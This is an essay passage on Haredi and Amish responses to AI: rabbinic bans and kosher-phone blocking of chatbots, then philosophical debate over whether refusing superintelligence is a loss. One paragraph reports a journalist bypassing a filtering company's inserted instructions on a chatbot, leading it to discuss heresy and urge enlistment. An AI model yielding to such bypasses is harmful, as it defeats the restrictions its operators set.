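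Many Hasidic Jews may also have ignored the AI bans of 2023. YS Gold reports in *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology* that most Hasidic communities in the New York area banned AI outright that spring. Yet in a 2025 informal survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week, and two-thirds asked it about religious law, according to *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), NEWSru.co.il's Russian summary of a Times of Israel report. The survey may have reached mainly people who were at ease with technology, so 94% is probably too high for the whole population, but even a much lower figure would mean that many people were ignoring their rabbis.

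On January 4, 2026, Rabbi Elya Ber Wachtfogel, who heads a yeshiva, or religious academy, in South Fallsburg, New York, called an emergency meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey. The elders of four Hasidic dynasties and of more than a dozen yeshivas attended. They had learned that people could reach AI services by phone number without an internet connection, according to Israel National News' *Rabbis in Lakewood warn of AI addiction*. They agreed on a communal day of prayer and fasting, with a half-day fast for people who could not otherwise carry out their daily duties. Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers* adds that schools and yeshivas were to set firm limits on AI on the day of the fast, and that communities would promote phones and phone lines that block it.

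Senior rabbis held a second meeting in Lakewood that Thursday, which The Yeshiva World covered in *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva*. They still had no date for the fast, and Keene thought it was unclear whether the fast would take place. In October 2026, The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI* described the fast only as planned. The rabbis' decisions could not bind all Haredim, because traditionalist Orthodoxy has no central governing body.

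Rabbis of the Gur dynasty set a more precise rule in February 2026, according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence*. They forbade any conversation with AI by phone or computer, even for work, including with automated customer service. Members may still use some tools that only produce an output, such as an image, under strict supervision. The rabbis worried that people had found in AI "a new, available and convenient friend" and had become addicted to its company. In Holmes County, by contrast, an Amish businessman may converse with a chatbot as much as he likes in the office, and the church relies on keeping the internet out of his home.

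In late May 2026, Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of the two branches of Satmar, gave a live emergency address to Satmar institutions around the world. Satmar is the largest Hasidic group (Tikvah, 2026). He told his followers to keep away from any device that can reach AI, including approved phones. Israel National News reported him saying that users, among them children and married students, were "descending directly into hell." He considered AI a worse threat than computers, videos and smartphones, for which he said there had been a solution. He had earlier told his followers to give up their smartphones or find another rebbe, though he allowed filtered internet on a computer for those who strictly needed it to earn a living.

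### Toil

The rabbis' most distinctive objection is about religious study. Haredi men study in yeshivas well into adulthood and rank this above a career. Rashi, the 11th-century commentator, wrote that the essence of a life based on the Torah is toiling in its study, which is called *ameilut* in Hebrew. The Lakewood rabbis thought the purpose of AI was to avoid this toil. One Haredi leader, who asked Keene not to name him, gave the example of getting a short Torah talk for the Sabbath meal from AI at the push of a button. He said the process mattered as well as the result, and he wanted people to open the book, come up with a question and find an answer.

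The objection therefore applies even when AI's output is accurate and interesting. Rabbi Malkiel Kotler applied this kind of reasoning to Jewish law at the second Lakewood meeting. Jews say a blessing over Torah study, and he said that Torah learned through AI would not warrant one. A reader of The Yeshiva World asked whether this covered someone who gets a reference from AI and then looks it up. The question is fair, because that person still reads the text itself.

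Some of the other objections are closer to Amish ones. A Haredi rabbi told Keene that people who get used to chatbots telling them what they want to hear won't be able to handle friction in real life, including in their marriages. The unnamed leader said that two Jews who study together connect the divine sparks within them, and that replacing one of them with a machine is "sterile."

Rabbis also fear for their authority. Binyamin Chuta, an Israeli authority on religious law, told the journalist Lir Spiriton that AI presents every opinion on a question, so people end up doing whatever is easiest for them. He expects AI to improve, but in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (2026) he says that even an AI that never made a mistake would be a rabbi "that gives permission for everything." A more common argument is that AI lacks something a ruling requires. In *AI Paskening Halacha*, on a website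 for Chabad Hasidim, the argument is that a ruling requires knowledge of the person who asks, including how observant that person is. Rabbis outside the Haredi world who use AI often agree that it shouldn't issue rulings. One of them, Aharon Harel, uses it almost daily but warns against treating it as an authority (Amar, *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch*, 2026).

### Keeping chatbots off kosher phones

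A kosher phone lacks most of a smartphone's functions. American versions can typically make calls, send texts and reach a bank account, according to Tikvah (2025). In Israel, a rabbinical committee promotes models that cannot text or use data. Rabbis there also run a telephone authority that blocks forbidden numbers, and the American rabbis were worried partly because they had no such authority. Schools can check that people comply. A 2020 photograph in JNS's *Ultra-Orthodox using basic cell phones miss missiles alerts* shows a teacher at the entrance to a Jerusalem school, holding up his phone to prove that it is kosher.

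By February 2026, American phone suppliers had begun to block chatbots on kosher phones. Software on several models now does this once the owner installs the latest update, according to Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a newsletter for Haredi educators. Two certifying bodies, the Technology Awareness Group (TAG) and the Va'ad HaKehillos, approve such phones. Yeshivas can also block the main AI numbers on their own lines. The list of these numbers is short, but it can never be complete because anyone can set up a new number that forwards calls to a chatbot.

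The newsletter also explains why a chatbot on a basic phone might do more harm than AI in an office. An office worker with internet access uses AI for particular tasks and gets news or the weather elsewhere, while someone without internet access gets everything from the chatbot, which becomes "their window to the world." A chatbot is therefore more useful to people who obey a stricter ban on the internet.

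Computer filters have worked badly. Spiriton tested a chatbot at a computer centre in Bnei Brak, a Haredi city in Israel, on a machine with the strictest level of filtering. The filtering company inserts instructions into the AI model. Within minutes she had got past them, and the chatbot was discussing theologies that deny a supreme being and encouraging a supposed yeshiva student to enlist in the army. Nobody can leave heresy out of a chatbot the way the Amish left texting out of their black-box phone, so the company has to rely on instructions to avoid the subject, which can fail.

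Stricter filters can also backfire. A Haredi man whom Spiriton calls David said several friends had uninstalled theirs because the filters made AI useless for work. Nechemia Gottlieb, who founded TAG, admitted that his organisation could not yet control AI effectively, and he regards the technology as a spiritual test. Rabbis have reason to worry about what gets through. A 21-year-old woman who had left a Hasidic community told Spiriton that AI had helped her think about leaving and plan how to tell her parents.

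Kosher phones have drawbacks, and communities depend on outsiders to make them. Hundreds of thousands of ultra-Orthodox Israelis with basic phones do not receive early warnings of Iranian missiles, according to JNS. When Israel prepared to shut down its older mobile networks, a telecom executive warned that the phones of at least 150,000 Haredim would stop working. The Yeshiva World's *WILL KOSHER PHONES GO DARK?* describes how the rabbinical committee rushed to find replacements, many of them from India and China.

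### Mockery and permitted uses

The Nation's article says that other Haredi groups mocked the Lakewood rabbis' attempt at a ban. Keene's reporting supports a weaker claim, that people inside and outside the Haredi world ridiculed it online. An Instagram post joked about the first "AI-generated fast." Under The Yeshiva World's report of the first meeting, some readers complained that the rabbis had never used AI, and a defender replied that rabbis can rule on cheeseburgers without eating one. Another reader agreed that AI was dangerous but called it crucial for business, and asked whether yeshivas would refuse donations of money made with it.

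Some Haredim have built alternatives. Within a few days of the Skverer ban, a Chabad Hasid named Moishy Goldstein created Kosher.Chat, a filtered chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. It officially answered only questions unrelated to the Torah, and would not give prayer times, according to Pardes' *Hasidic approaches to AI* (2025). In 2025, members of Chabad proposed a chatbot for religious questions to Moshe Koppel, a professor who heads the nonprofit Dicta. The result, Rav Dicta, draws on rabbinic literature. Koppel intends it mainly for study and says it should not replace a rabbi.

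Other people make exceptions for themselves. The Nation quotes a woman on an Orthodox forum who used AI to cope with daily life and asked whether she was a horrible person for ignoring the rabbis. She couldn't believe that God would rather she be "completely dysfunctional than use this tool." Chuta opposes AI, but says that two of his daughters use it regularly in graphic design and accounting.

### Using AI and building it

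All these decisions concern what members may use. The Lakewood rabbis set a standard for their own homes, yeshivas and schools, and asked nothing of OpenAI or any government. None of the Haredi bans, and none of the Amish decisions that German describes, addresses whether anyone should build superintelligence. A ruling on that question may exist but be hard to find, because Amish churches rarely write their rules down and Haredi rabbis often issue theirs in Hebrew or Yiddish.

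Lakewood Alerts reported that the rabbis met to confront an "existential spiritual danger." They meant a danger to religious life, not to human survival.

A few rabbis have considered machines more capable than today's. In *AI for Halacha*, an Orthodox rabbi's advice column, Mann (2026) allows that machines might someday surpass humans in remembering, analysing and applying religious law. The argument from toil would apply more strongly to such a machine, because it could spare students more of the work. But students could meet that objection by not using the machine, and the objection gives them no reason to stop anyone else from building it.

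The closest thing to a judgement that AI endangers everyone is a second-hand remark. David told Spiriton about a recent meeting in his community, one of the most hostile to technology, at which a rabbi said that AI "will destroy the world," though the rabbi may have meant the Haredi world. Another rabbi at the meeting said that banning the internet was no longer possible, and David concluded that all they could still discuss was how much access members should have.

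## The view that a community can refuse and lose nothing

The Amish and Haredi rulings on AI cover only their own members. Most of the people who draw a lesson for all humanity from such communities are outsiders. Much of the case comes from Bill McKibben, a Methodist who lives in Vermont; Wendell Berry, a Kentucky farmer, poet and novelist; and Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer who lives in rural Ireland. All three think that people can do without many machines and still live a complete life, but their reasons differ. Some of the reasons justify a community in refusing a technology for itself, while others, if they are right, justify refusing it on behalf of everyone.

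### McKibben's "enough"

*Enough* is mostly about germline genetic engineering, which changes genes that a child will pass on to later generations. McKibben also writes about robotics and nanotechnology, and his argument about nanotechnology is the most relevant to superintelligence, because he grants that the technology works. In *More Than Enough*, a May 2003 article in The Ecologist, he supposes that nanotechnology does everything its supporters hope for and that nobody loses control of it. Machines could then turn dirt into steak at the touch of a button. He calls this "both the best-case scenario and the worst-case scenario," because the machines would abolish the work of survival and he believes that human meaning "is produced by human effort."

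In the central passage of his book, McKibben asks readers to declare that they live long enough and have enough ease, possessions, intelligence and capability. He limits this to "most of us in the West." Steven Martinovich quotes the passage in his Christian Science Monitor review, *'Please, sir, could I have less?'*

Margaret Atwood, reviewing Bill McKibben's *Enough* for The New York Review of Books, took the title to mean that human beings as they are, with perhaps a few improvements, are "already a feast." By her account, McKibben accepts vitamin pills, hormones, plastic surgery and the screening of embryos for heritable disease, but rejects splicing in new genes. He also admits that what he rejects is attractive, and compares objecting to immortality with arguing against ice cream.

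McKibben draws the line there because an upgrade can take something away from the person who receives it. He is a keen runner, and he writes that if his parents had altered his body to make him faster, running would have lost its meaning for him because the achievement would no longer have been his own. Talbott (2003), in *Me and My Double Helixes*, replied that parents already shape a child's body through diet, encouragement and neglect, and nobody thinks this makes the child's running meaningless. He added that if engineered genes would turn a person into a robot, then ordinary genes have already done so. This is a good objection to McKibben's argument about genes, but a weaker one to his argument about nanotechnology, which concerns whether anything worth doing is left for people to do.

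"What makes us unique is that we can restrain ourselves," McKibben writes in a passage that Talbott quotes. His examples of restraint include the Amish, the samurai who gave up guns and the Chinese who abandoned their advanced sea power. But according to Martinovich, he also concedes that only authoritarian governments have been even remotely successful in holding back progress. That concession is hard to reconcile with the Amish example. The Amish are a voluntary group refusing technologies for themselves, and their example doesn't show how a free country would refuse them for all its citizens.

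McKibben later extended the argument to AI. Around the time his book *Falter* came out in 2019, Scientific American reported that he now saw AI and human genetic engineering as existential threats alongside climate change. In the book, he suggests that humans have "grown powerful enough as a species" and should now share and control the power they have. He still wants some new technology, especially solar panels, which he sees as a means of repair more than of growth. Russell Arben Fox's *The Wonderfully (if Perhaps Insufficiently) Radical Bill McKibben*, published in Front Porch Republic, admires these views but finds that they lack a strong account of what a human being is. That gap matters because people can't judge how much technology is enough without some idea of what they need it for.

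### Berry's hayfield

Berry farmed with horses and wrote about why. Kevin Kelly quotes him in *Why Technology Can't Fulfill*, on The Technium. In one passage, from *The Gift of Good Land*, Berry and his neighbours bring in alfalfa on a hot afternoon, with no breeze in the field and more heat under the barn's tin roof. "It was miserable, no doubt about it," he writes. Afterwards they sit in the shade of an elm, telling stories and laughing, and he calls it a pleasing day. He explains that they finished the job, the hay was good, and they like each other and work together because they want to. Six months later, on a freezing evening, he feeds that hay to his horses and goes in to supper satisfied.

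Berry accepted tools he thought were better. He owned a horse-drawn mowing machine, the International High Gear No. 9, and considered it an improvement on the scythe and on every earlier model in its line. He had used it in his hayfield while a neighbour mowed there with a tractor, and he reported that the tractor was faster but did not do better work. An economist would answer that doing the same work in less time is better, since the farmer can spend the hours he saves on something else. Berry would have to say that the hours in the field were not a loss, and his evidence for that is the story about the alfalfa.

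Kelly objects that Berry's ideal technology dates from about 1940, when Berry was a small boy on a farm with horses. It would be an odd coincidence if tools had reached their peak just then. This is a fair objection to treating Berry's stopping point as right for everyone, but it doesn't undermine his method. Berry asks of each tool whether the work gets better and whether people still do it together, and a person could ask those questions in any year.

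A superintelligence would easily pass the first of those tests, because its work would be both better and faster. A follower of Berry could object only on the second test, which is about what happens to the people.

Hayden Nesbit's recent *The Mad Farmer on Claude, AI, and the Church* applies Berry to AI but doesn't use him to argue for refusal. It starts from Berry's advice, in a poem, to do something every day "that won't compute." Nesbit thinks AI may soon surpass any human in accuracy, and that what will matter then is whether people embrace their own limits. His model is the biblical Abraham, who trained his household to fight but stayed out of a war until his nephew Lot was captured. Nesbit argues that Christians should be skilled users of technology who reserve the right to opt out. A church could follow that advice whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

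### Kingsnorth's lines

In *Against the Machine* (2025), Kingsnorth attacks much more than AI. Repp, in *Against the Machine by Paul Kingsnorth*, notes that Kingsnorth spends as much of the book on cars, smartphones and lawnmowers as on AI, and that he calls all the cultural forces behind them "the Machine." The Washington Free Beacon's *Witness to the Great Unsettling* quotes a passage in which he describes a combination of money, state power and coercive technology waging "an ongoing war against roots and against limits." He thinks it destroys people's connection to their past, their people, their place and prayer.

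In a 2023 essay for The Free Press, Kingsnorth, who had joined the Eastern Orthodox Church two years earlier, proposed a religious remedy, technological ascesis, modelled on the Christian practice of self-denial. He himself would not use a smartphone, a health passport or state digital currency, or scan QR codes, and he kept his computer off at weekends. Brad East writes in Commonweal that Kingsnorth's book divides technological ascetics into the "cooked", who use the internet while resisting it, as Kingsnorth does to earn his living, and the "raw", who leave it altogether.

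Kingsnorth's alarm about AI seems to call for more than this. In the same essay he wonders whether the people building it are bringing in a malevolent spiritual being, and says moderation will not be enough if people are helping to build their own replacement. Yet the most radical step he describes is to destroy your smartphone, give up the internet and form a community with others who have done the same. He wrote of the 2023 open letter that asked for a moratorium on AI development, "No moratorium resulted from this plea, and it never will." In a 2026 interview, Isthmus' *Paul Kingsnorth warns of dark times*, he said he no longer had any faith that a political movement would deliver what he hoped for.

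His campaign Writers Against AI, launched in early 2026, follows the same pattern. Writers who join promise not to use AI in their work or to support other writers who do, according to *Författare startar internationell kampanj mot AI* (2026), a post on the Swedish blog Att vandra i skönhet i världen. Mortise & Tenon Magazine notes that he is not collecting money or founding an organisation. Writers can keep these promises even if every AI company continues as before.

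Reviewers found the book's positive proposal hard to pin down. Charles Carman wrote in *The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’*, in The New Atlantis, that some of the grand claims are too vague to be correct or incorrect. The closest he found to a programme was "reactionary radicalism," a way of life built on tradition, a local place and prayer. Kingsnorth defends it by saying that the moral economy rarely makes rational sense but "makes human sense." Somebody who doesn't already feel this will want to know what a person loses by living otherwise, and there are at least four answers.

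### Obedience

On one view, the purpose of life is to obey God, so a technology's benefits count only if they help a person do that. This is close to the Amish ideal of Gelassenheit. The speed of a car has no value in itself, but it matters that the car might keep a member from visiting the sick, because God asks members to do so. A member who goes without a convenience therefore loses nothing, unlike one who breaks her vow or drifts away from the church.

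Someone who holds this view can consistently say that a perfect superintelligence would offer her nothing she needs. But the same reasoning would equally justify refusing anaesthetics or clean water. If no deprivation counts as a loss, the view can't help us decide which technologies are worth having. The Amish don't live by this view alone. They go to hospital, and some of their dairy farmers accepted refrigeration to stay in business, so they must think health and a livelihood matter.

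Obedience is a reason to refuse mainly for people who have promised to obey. Amish churches do not apply the Ordnung to their own unbaptized teenagers, let alone to their neighbours. Obedience would be a reason for everyone only if the command were addressed to everyone. Kingsnorth suggests such a command when he describes AI as an attempt to build a god, and one of his essays is subtitled "On Refusing the Temptation to Make & Be Gods." If making a god is idolatry, then nobody should do it. An atheist has no reason to accept this, and a believer would have to accept it even if superintelligence made everybody happier. The argument therefore does not depend on whether the Amish are content.

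### Sufficiency

McKibben's word "enough" suggests a different idea, that goods stop adding value once a person has a certain amount of them. People lose out if they have less than that, but once they have enough, a longer life or a cleverer machine adds nothing. Unlike obedience, this idea requires no religious belief, and many people already apply it to food or money.

This view has a strict and a moderate version. In the strict version, if 85 years is long enough, a healthy 86th year is worth nothing, which few people of 85 would accept. In the moderate version, the 86th year is worth something, but less than the years before it, and each further year is worth less again. The moderate version is much easier to believe, but it implies that a community loses a little by refusing, rather than nothing.

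Sufficiency supports refusal by everyone only if everyone already has enough. McKibben's own passage covers only most people in the West. A family without clean water or a doctor is below any reasonable threshold, and if superintelligence could bring them above it, going without it would be a real loss to them. The same is true of sick people in rich countries. McKibben writes about a childhood friend, Kathy, who died of cystic fibrosis, and he could hardly say that she had lived long enough. He answers that ordinary medicine can deal with such diseases without germline engineering, and for cystic fibrosis he may be right. For diseases that ordinary medicine has failed to cure, a defender of sufficiency has to argue either that it will find a cure in time without superintelligence, or that the cure is not worth the danger, which is an argument about risk rather than sufficiency.

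So sufficiency gives a comfortable community a good reason to stop acquiring things, but it gives humanity a reason to stop only once everyone has enough, or if there is another way to get them there.

### Effort and mutual need

Berry, and McKibben in *More Than Enough*, treat effort as part of what makes a life good. McKibben describes a neighbour who grows organic potatoes and spends the whole year working out when to plant, water and pick. He is not rich, but McKibben thinks he is deeply happy. If a machine could make potatoes out of dirt, the neighbour could still grow his own, but nobody would need them. On this view, a labour-saving machine takes away part of what the labour was for, even when the product is just as good.

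The same is true of needing other people. Kelly, who does not share Berry's conclusions, describes Amish neighbours who will pay your hospital bill or build you a house for free and, more importantly, let you do the same for them. Someone with good insurance also gets the bill paid, but he and his neighbours lose the chance to be useful to each other.

Eric Brende's experience is some evidence that outsiders can come to value this way of life. He gave up an engineering degree at MIT and lived beside an Old Order community for more than two years without power tools or electric appliances, as he recounts in his book *Better Off*. By Kelly's account, Brende found the manual work satisfying and had more leisure than ever before, because he no longer commuted, shopped much or looked after complicated equipment. He was one person who had sought out such a life, so his report doesn't show how most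 people would feel. But he had also lived with modern technology, so his satisfaction can't be explained by his having known nothing else.

A defender of machines can point out that people still make an effort when they don't have to. McKibben himself mentions that people run marathons to create meaning, even though cars are faster. Superintelligence wouldn't stop anyone from running, gardening or writing poems. McKibben replies by describing how enthusiasts expect people to spend their free time. One of them imagined needlework on cloth that sounds a gentle alarm at each wrong stitch, and sword fights with deadly wounds that future medicine could heal. McKibben finds this deadening. Whether he is right depends on whether a hobby can give a person what they would get from a job that others rely on. Some retired people thrive on hobbies and others miss being useful, so the answer probably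 differs from person to person.

Ian Harber makes a more practical objection in a 2026 Mere Orthodoxy essay on Kingsnorth's book. He says the newest AI tools do work that had required people to act like machines, such as writing code and fixing spreadsheets. Someone he knows, who had never written code, used such tools to build a business idea in four days for $350, when it would normally have taken six months and $50,000. Harber wants to "let the machines push the pixels" so that people have more time for families, neighbours and worship. This is persuasive about office software, but it relies on a division between machine work and human work, and a superintelligence would be better than people at both, including giving advice and planning lessons. Harber says he doesn't want pastors to outsource their sermons. With a superintelligence, his churches would have to refuse something that worked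 better, for the sake of the people who would otherwise do the work, as the Amish do.

Of the four reasons, this one fits the Amish record best, and it is a reason for a community to refuse together. One person can't preserve mutual need alone. Berry, for example, needed neighbours who would come and help with the hay. A district can preserve mutual need by agreeing that nobody will own a car or buy commercial insurance.

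McKibben wants the Amish example to support refusal by everyone, and claims that nanotechnology is "simply too powerful a technology to allow human meaning to exist in its shadow." But the Amish, his favourite example, have lived alongside tractors and the electric grid for a century, and by his account their lives are full of meaning. If a community can keep its way of life while its neighbours use the machines, the neighbours don't need to give them up. To justify a worldwide refusal, McKibben has to show that some technologies would destroy the meaning even of lives that exclude them. Superintelligence might do that, for example if nobody outside would buy anything an Amish workshop made, but the experience of the Amish with earlier machines is not evidence that it would.

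### Attachment to what already exists

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen, a Marxist, gave a reason for refusing improvements that depends on neither God nor work. In his essay "Rescuing Conservatism," he argued that people are right to have a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. If something is valuable, we have a reason to keep that particular thing, even when we could replace it with something slightly more valuable. Most people wouldn't trade an old friend for a slightly wittier stranger, and it would be strange to call that a mistake.

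Here the loss is that a particular thing disappears, even if something better replaces it. Kingsnorth's attachment to place and past reflects this idea of loss, as does a passage about Stonehenge in McKibben's *Falter*. McKibben writes that the monument still moves us because people genetically very much like us built it, and that they are much more like us than our own grandchildren would be if we redesigned their genes. Even if those grandchildren were cleverer and happier than we are, he would think something had been lost.

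Cohen's conservative accepts a loss, since he admits that the replacement would be better and turns it down anyway. A large enough improvement can outweigh his bias, and Cohen did not think that an injustice deserved protection just because it was old.

This reason applies more widely than the others when the thing in danger belongs to everyone. An Amish district can protect its own customs by its own rules, but it can't protect human languages, wild places or the human species if somebody elsewhere builds a machine that destroys them. People who value those things have a reason to want nobody to build it. But the reason applies only to technologies that replace what exists. Cohen's conservative would have no objection to a superintelligence that left the languages and wild places alone and added new things beside them.

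Attachment to existing things can also count in favour of building superintelligence. The existing things people care about most are other people, all of whom will die. A woman whose mother has dementia is attached to one irreplaceable person, and if superintelligence could save her mother, her conservatism would give her a reason to want it.

### Ninety-five against a hundred

These reasons lead to very different conclusions about how much danger would be worth accepting. The following numbers are invented only to show the structure of the argument.

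If a good future without superintelligence is worth 95, the best future with it 100 and a failure 0, building it has the higher expected value only if the chance of failure is below 5%. In general, if *v* is the value of the future without superintelligence and *b* the value of the best future with it, the chance of failure must be below 1 − *v*/*b*.

Now suppose value has no ceiling, so a future with more people living better lives for longer is always worth more. Superintelligence could make the future vastly larger. If the best future with it is worth a million and a good future without it is worth 100, building it has the higher expected value as long as the chance of failure is below 99.99%.

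| Future without superintelligence | Best future with it | Build only if the chance of failure is below | Who might think so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | no chance is low enough | someone who holds strict sufficiency, or for whom only obedience counts |
| 95 | 60 | no chance is low enough | McKibben, if the machines abolish meaningful work |
| 95 | 100 | 5% | someone who holds moderate sufficiency |
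| 100 | 1,000,000 | 99.99% | someone who thinks value has no ceiling |

In the second row, even a perfectly safe superintelligence would be a mistake, so people who agree with McKibben don't need to argue about the danger. People who hold the view in the third row do, because a developer who could honestly put the risk at 1% would win the argument. Cohen's conservative doesn't fit neatly into any row, because how he ranks two futures depends on which things exist when he chooses, and a single number for each future leaves that out.

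The third and fourth rows differ in what they measure as well as in their scores. Amish contentment is evidence of how good a life is for the person living it. If the scores measure that, 95 is plausible, at least for people with Amish values. But the two rows differ on whether a larger or longer future is worth more, and Amish contentment is no evidence about that. People who, like Bostrom and Ord, care about all of humanity's potential could accept everything the Amish say about their own lives and still reject the 95.

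Someone who is 90% confident in the third row and 10% confident in the fourth might average the two. A future without superintelligence then scores 95.5 and the best future with it scores 100,090, so she should accept a risk of up to about 99.9%. Many people will distrust a method that lets a 10% doubt outweigh a view held with 90% confidence, either because the two rows do not share a common unit or because no sane person bets everything on a remote chance of an enormous prize. A defender of "enough" needs a reply of this kind, because being fairly confident that 95 is right does not protect that view from the averaging.

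The table also leaves out waiting, since it compares only building with never building. If value has no ceiling, and a century's delay would cut the chance of failure from 50% to 10%, then waiting raises the expected value of building from 500,000 to 900,000 and loses very little by comparison. Someone who thinks permanent refusal would be a disaster can therefore have the strongest reason of anyone to refuse for now.

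All of these calculations are about a choice humanity makes as a whole. A single community that refuses superintelligence while others build it gives up the benefits and still bears the risk.

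## The view that refusal is a loss even to the contented

Most critics of McKibben and Berry accept that people can be content with few machines, but deny that this settles whether refusal is a loss. Some point to losses that members of a refusing community would recognise. Others appeal to things the members rank low, such as discovery or the size of humanity's future, and a member can answer that she never wanted them.

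### Discovery

Kevin Kelly likes the Amish and once lived a little like them. He writes in *The Technium* that about a million hippies moved to small farms and communes in the late 1960s, where they ground flour by hand, kept bees and built houses of sun-dried clay. Kelly was one of them, and he later edited the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which taught people how to do such things. He found the life deeply satisfying for a while, but he left, as the others gradually did, because it offered too few choices.

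Kelly accepts that the Amish are content, but he complains that they "trade discovery for contentment." An Amish life can fulfil a farmer, a tradesman or a housewife, but Kelly asks what it offers a mathematical genius or someone who might spend all day composing music. He thinks human nature keeps changing along with people's tools, so people can't find out what they are capable of without trying new ones. In *What Technology Wants*, he imagines Mozart born before anyone had invented the piano. Mozart might then have been cheerful without ever suspecting what he lacked.

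Kelly also calls this way of life selfish. Web designers, accountants and nurses can do their work only because other people invented the tools and methods for it, so people who stop inventing limit other people's lives as well as their own.

An Old Order man in his thirties, whom Kelly calls Leon Hoffman, stayed with Kelly for a week. Hoffman had left school after eighth grade, as Amish children do, but later went to college and hoped to study medicine. According to Kelly, many former Amish have become doctors, but nobody who stayed in the Old Order church has. Kelly asked him whether the good things in Amish life would survive if children stayed at school until tenth grade. Hoffman replied that teenagers ache to be useful and learn more by doing real things. He was an exception to Kelly's claim that the Amish have no place for unusual ambitions, but he had to go outside the community to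 pursue his.

Some of the Amish and their admirers answer that many of the choices technology offers are fake or meaningless, and that others are traps. Kelly concedes some truth in this, but he says that more than two million people a day leave their villages for the city, and that "they can't all be bewitched." That figure can't be right, since it would mean about a tenth of humanity moved every year, and Kelly halves it a few lines later. Even a much smaller number would show that many villagers want what cities offer. But people also move because they need wages, and a village without work is a poor comparison for an Amish district, where the neighbours will rebuild your barn.

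Kelly also assumes that discovery is worth more than contentment. An Amish woman can agree that she will never learn what else she might have become and still deny that she has lost anything, because she is trying to yield to God and her community. An Amish boy who longs to compose does lose something he wants. So Kelly is right that some people lose something when their community refuses a technology, but he hasn't shown that the contented ones do.

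His examples are hard to apply to superintelligence. A world without it would still have mathematicians and composers, while building it would create a machine better than any person at both jobs. People might use it to discover far more about themselves, or it might leave them little to discover.

### The size of the future

Bostrom and Ord are concerned about curtailing humanity's potential, which could happen even if nobody alive felt the loss. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, Ord said that humanity has about a million years left if it lasts as long as a typical species, and could last much longer if it reached other stars. He said life could also be far better, since people's best experiences already far surpass their ordinary days and might one day become ordinary.

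Ord gave Fitch grim examples of lost potential, such as a catastrophe that leaves people as foragers for ever or a totalitarian regime that takes over the world. But he also said that institutions determined never to fail even once might overreach, leaving our potential "diminished in a different way" without our noticing. A permanent ban on superintelligence could do this, although Ord did not use that example.

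Applied to superintelligence, the argument is that the value of the future depends on how many people live in it and how good their lives are, and that without superintelligence there would be fewer people or worse lives than there could have been. People who grew up in that future would be used to it and would not miss what never existed, so their contentment would not show how much had been lost.

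The third step is hard to deny, because nobody can miss a civilization that never existed. The first is easier to reject, because someone can hold that people who never exist lose nothing. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, in contrast to an impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist in future. On a person-affecting view, a small, contented population loses nothing by being small.

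The second step is also open to doubt. Ord's million years don't obviously require superintelligence, since contented farmers could last that long if nothing killed them first. Bostrom would reply that something probably would kill them, because other powerful technologies will add to the dangers they face, and that a superintelligence might remove many of those dangers.

The argument therefore relies on a standard of value that the Amish need not share. People who do share it would reject permanent refusal but could accept a long delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that for someone who counts all possible future people, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

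### The lives that delay would cost

Bostrom has since made an argument, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that counts only the interests of people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could find cures for disease and ways to reverse ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." He compares building it to undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

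His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, he supposes, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it immediately kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success raised the average time people have left from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

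Bostrom then considers waiting, which gives researchers time to make the system safer while people go on dying. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, his formula gives a best launch time of about nine years, when the danger has fallen to about 19%. He finds that long delays are worthwhile only when the danger starts very high and falls neither very fast nor very slowly. He does not claim that these models settle what governments should do.

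This argument comes much closer to refuting the claim of no loss, because it relies on something that members of refusing communities also want. The Amish, for example, go to hospital when they are ill. Bostrom adds that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence than people who are satisfied and secure. This weakens any inference from contented communities to humanity as a whole, because contented people have the least to gain from an early launch.

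The prospect of living 1,400 years will not persuade someone who holds the strict version of sufficiency. Bostrom calls a similar idea the "full cup" view and grants that it would justify much longer delays. But he suspects that people find it appealing because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might end. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how reluctant patients were to give up time. This is good evidence that people still want to live after 80, but not that they would risk their lives for another thousand years.

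The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks most people would refuse the gamble. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects most would dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. He cites no survey, but Bostrom himself says that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. When Bostrom allows for this kind of caution, the optimal waits in his models are somewhat longer.

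Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and never mentions consent. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A defender of Bostrom could demand the same agreement before a permanent ban, because the people who would die for lack of a cure have not agreed to the ban either.

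People also care about things that Bostrom's count of life-years omits. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter mentioned the wish "to live in a world which they understand." That is part of what an Amish district protects. A person who values it highly enough could reasonably prefer a world without superintelligence while admitting that dying at 80 is a loss.

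### Contentment under narrow options

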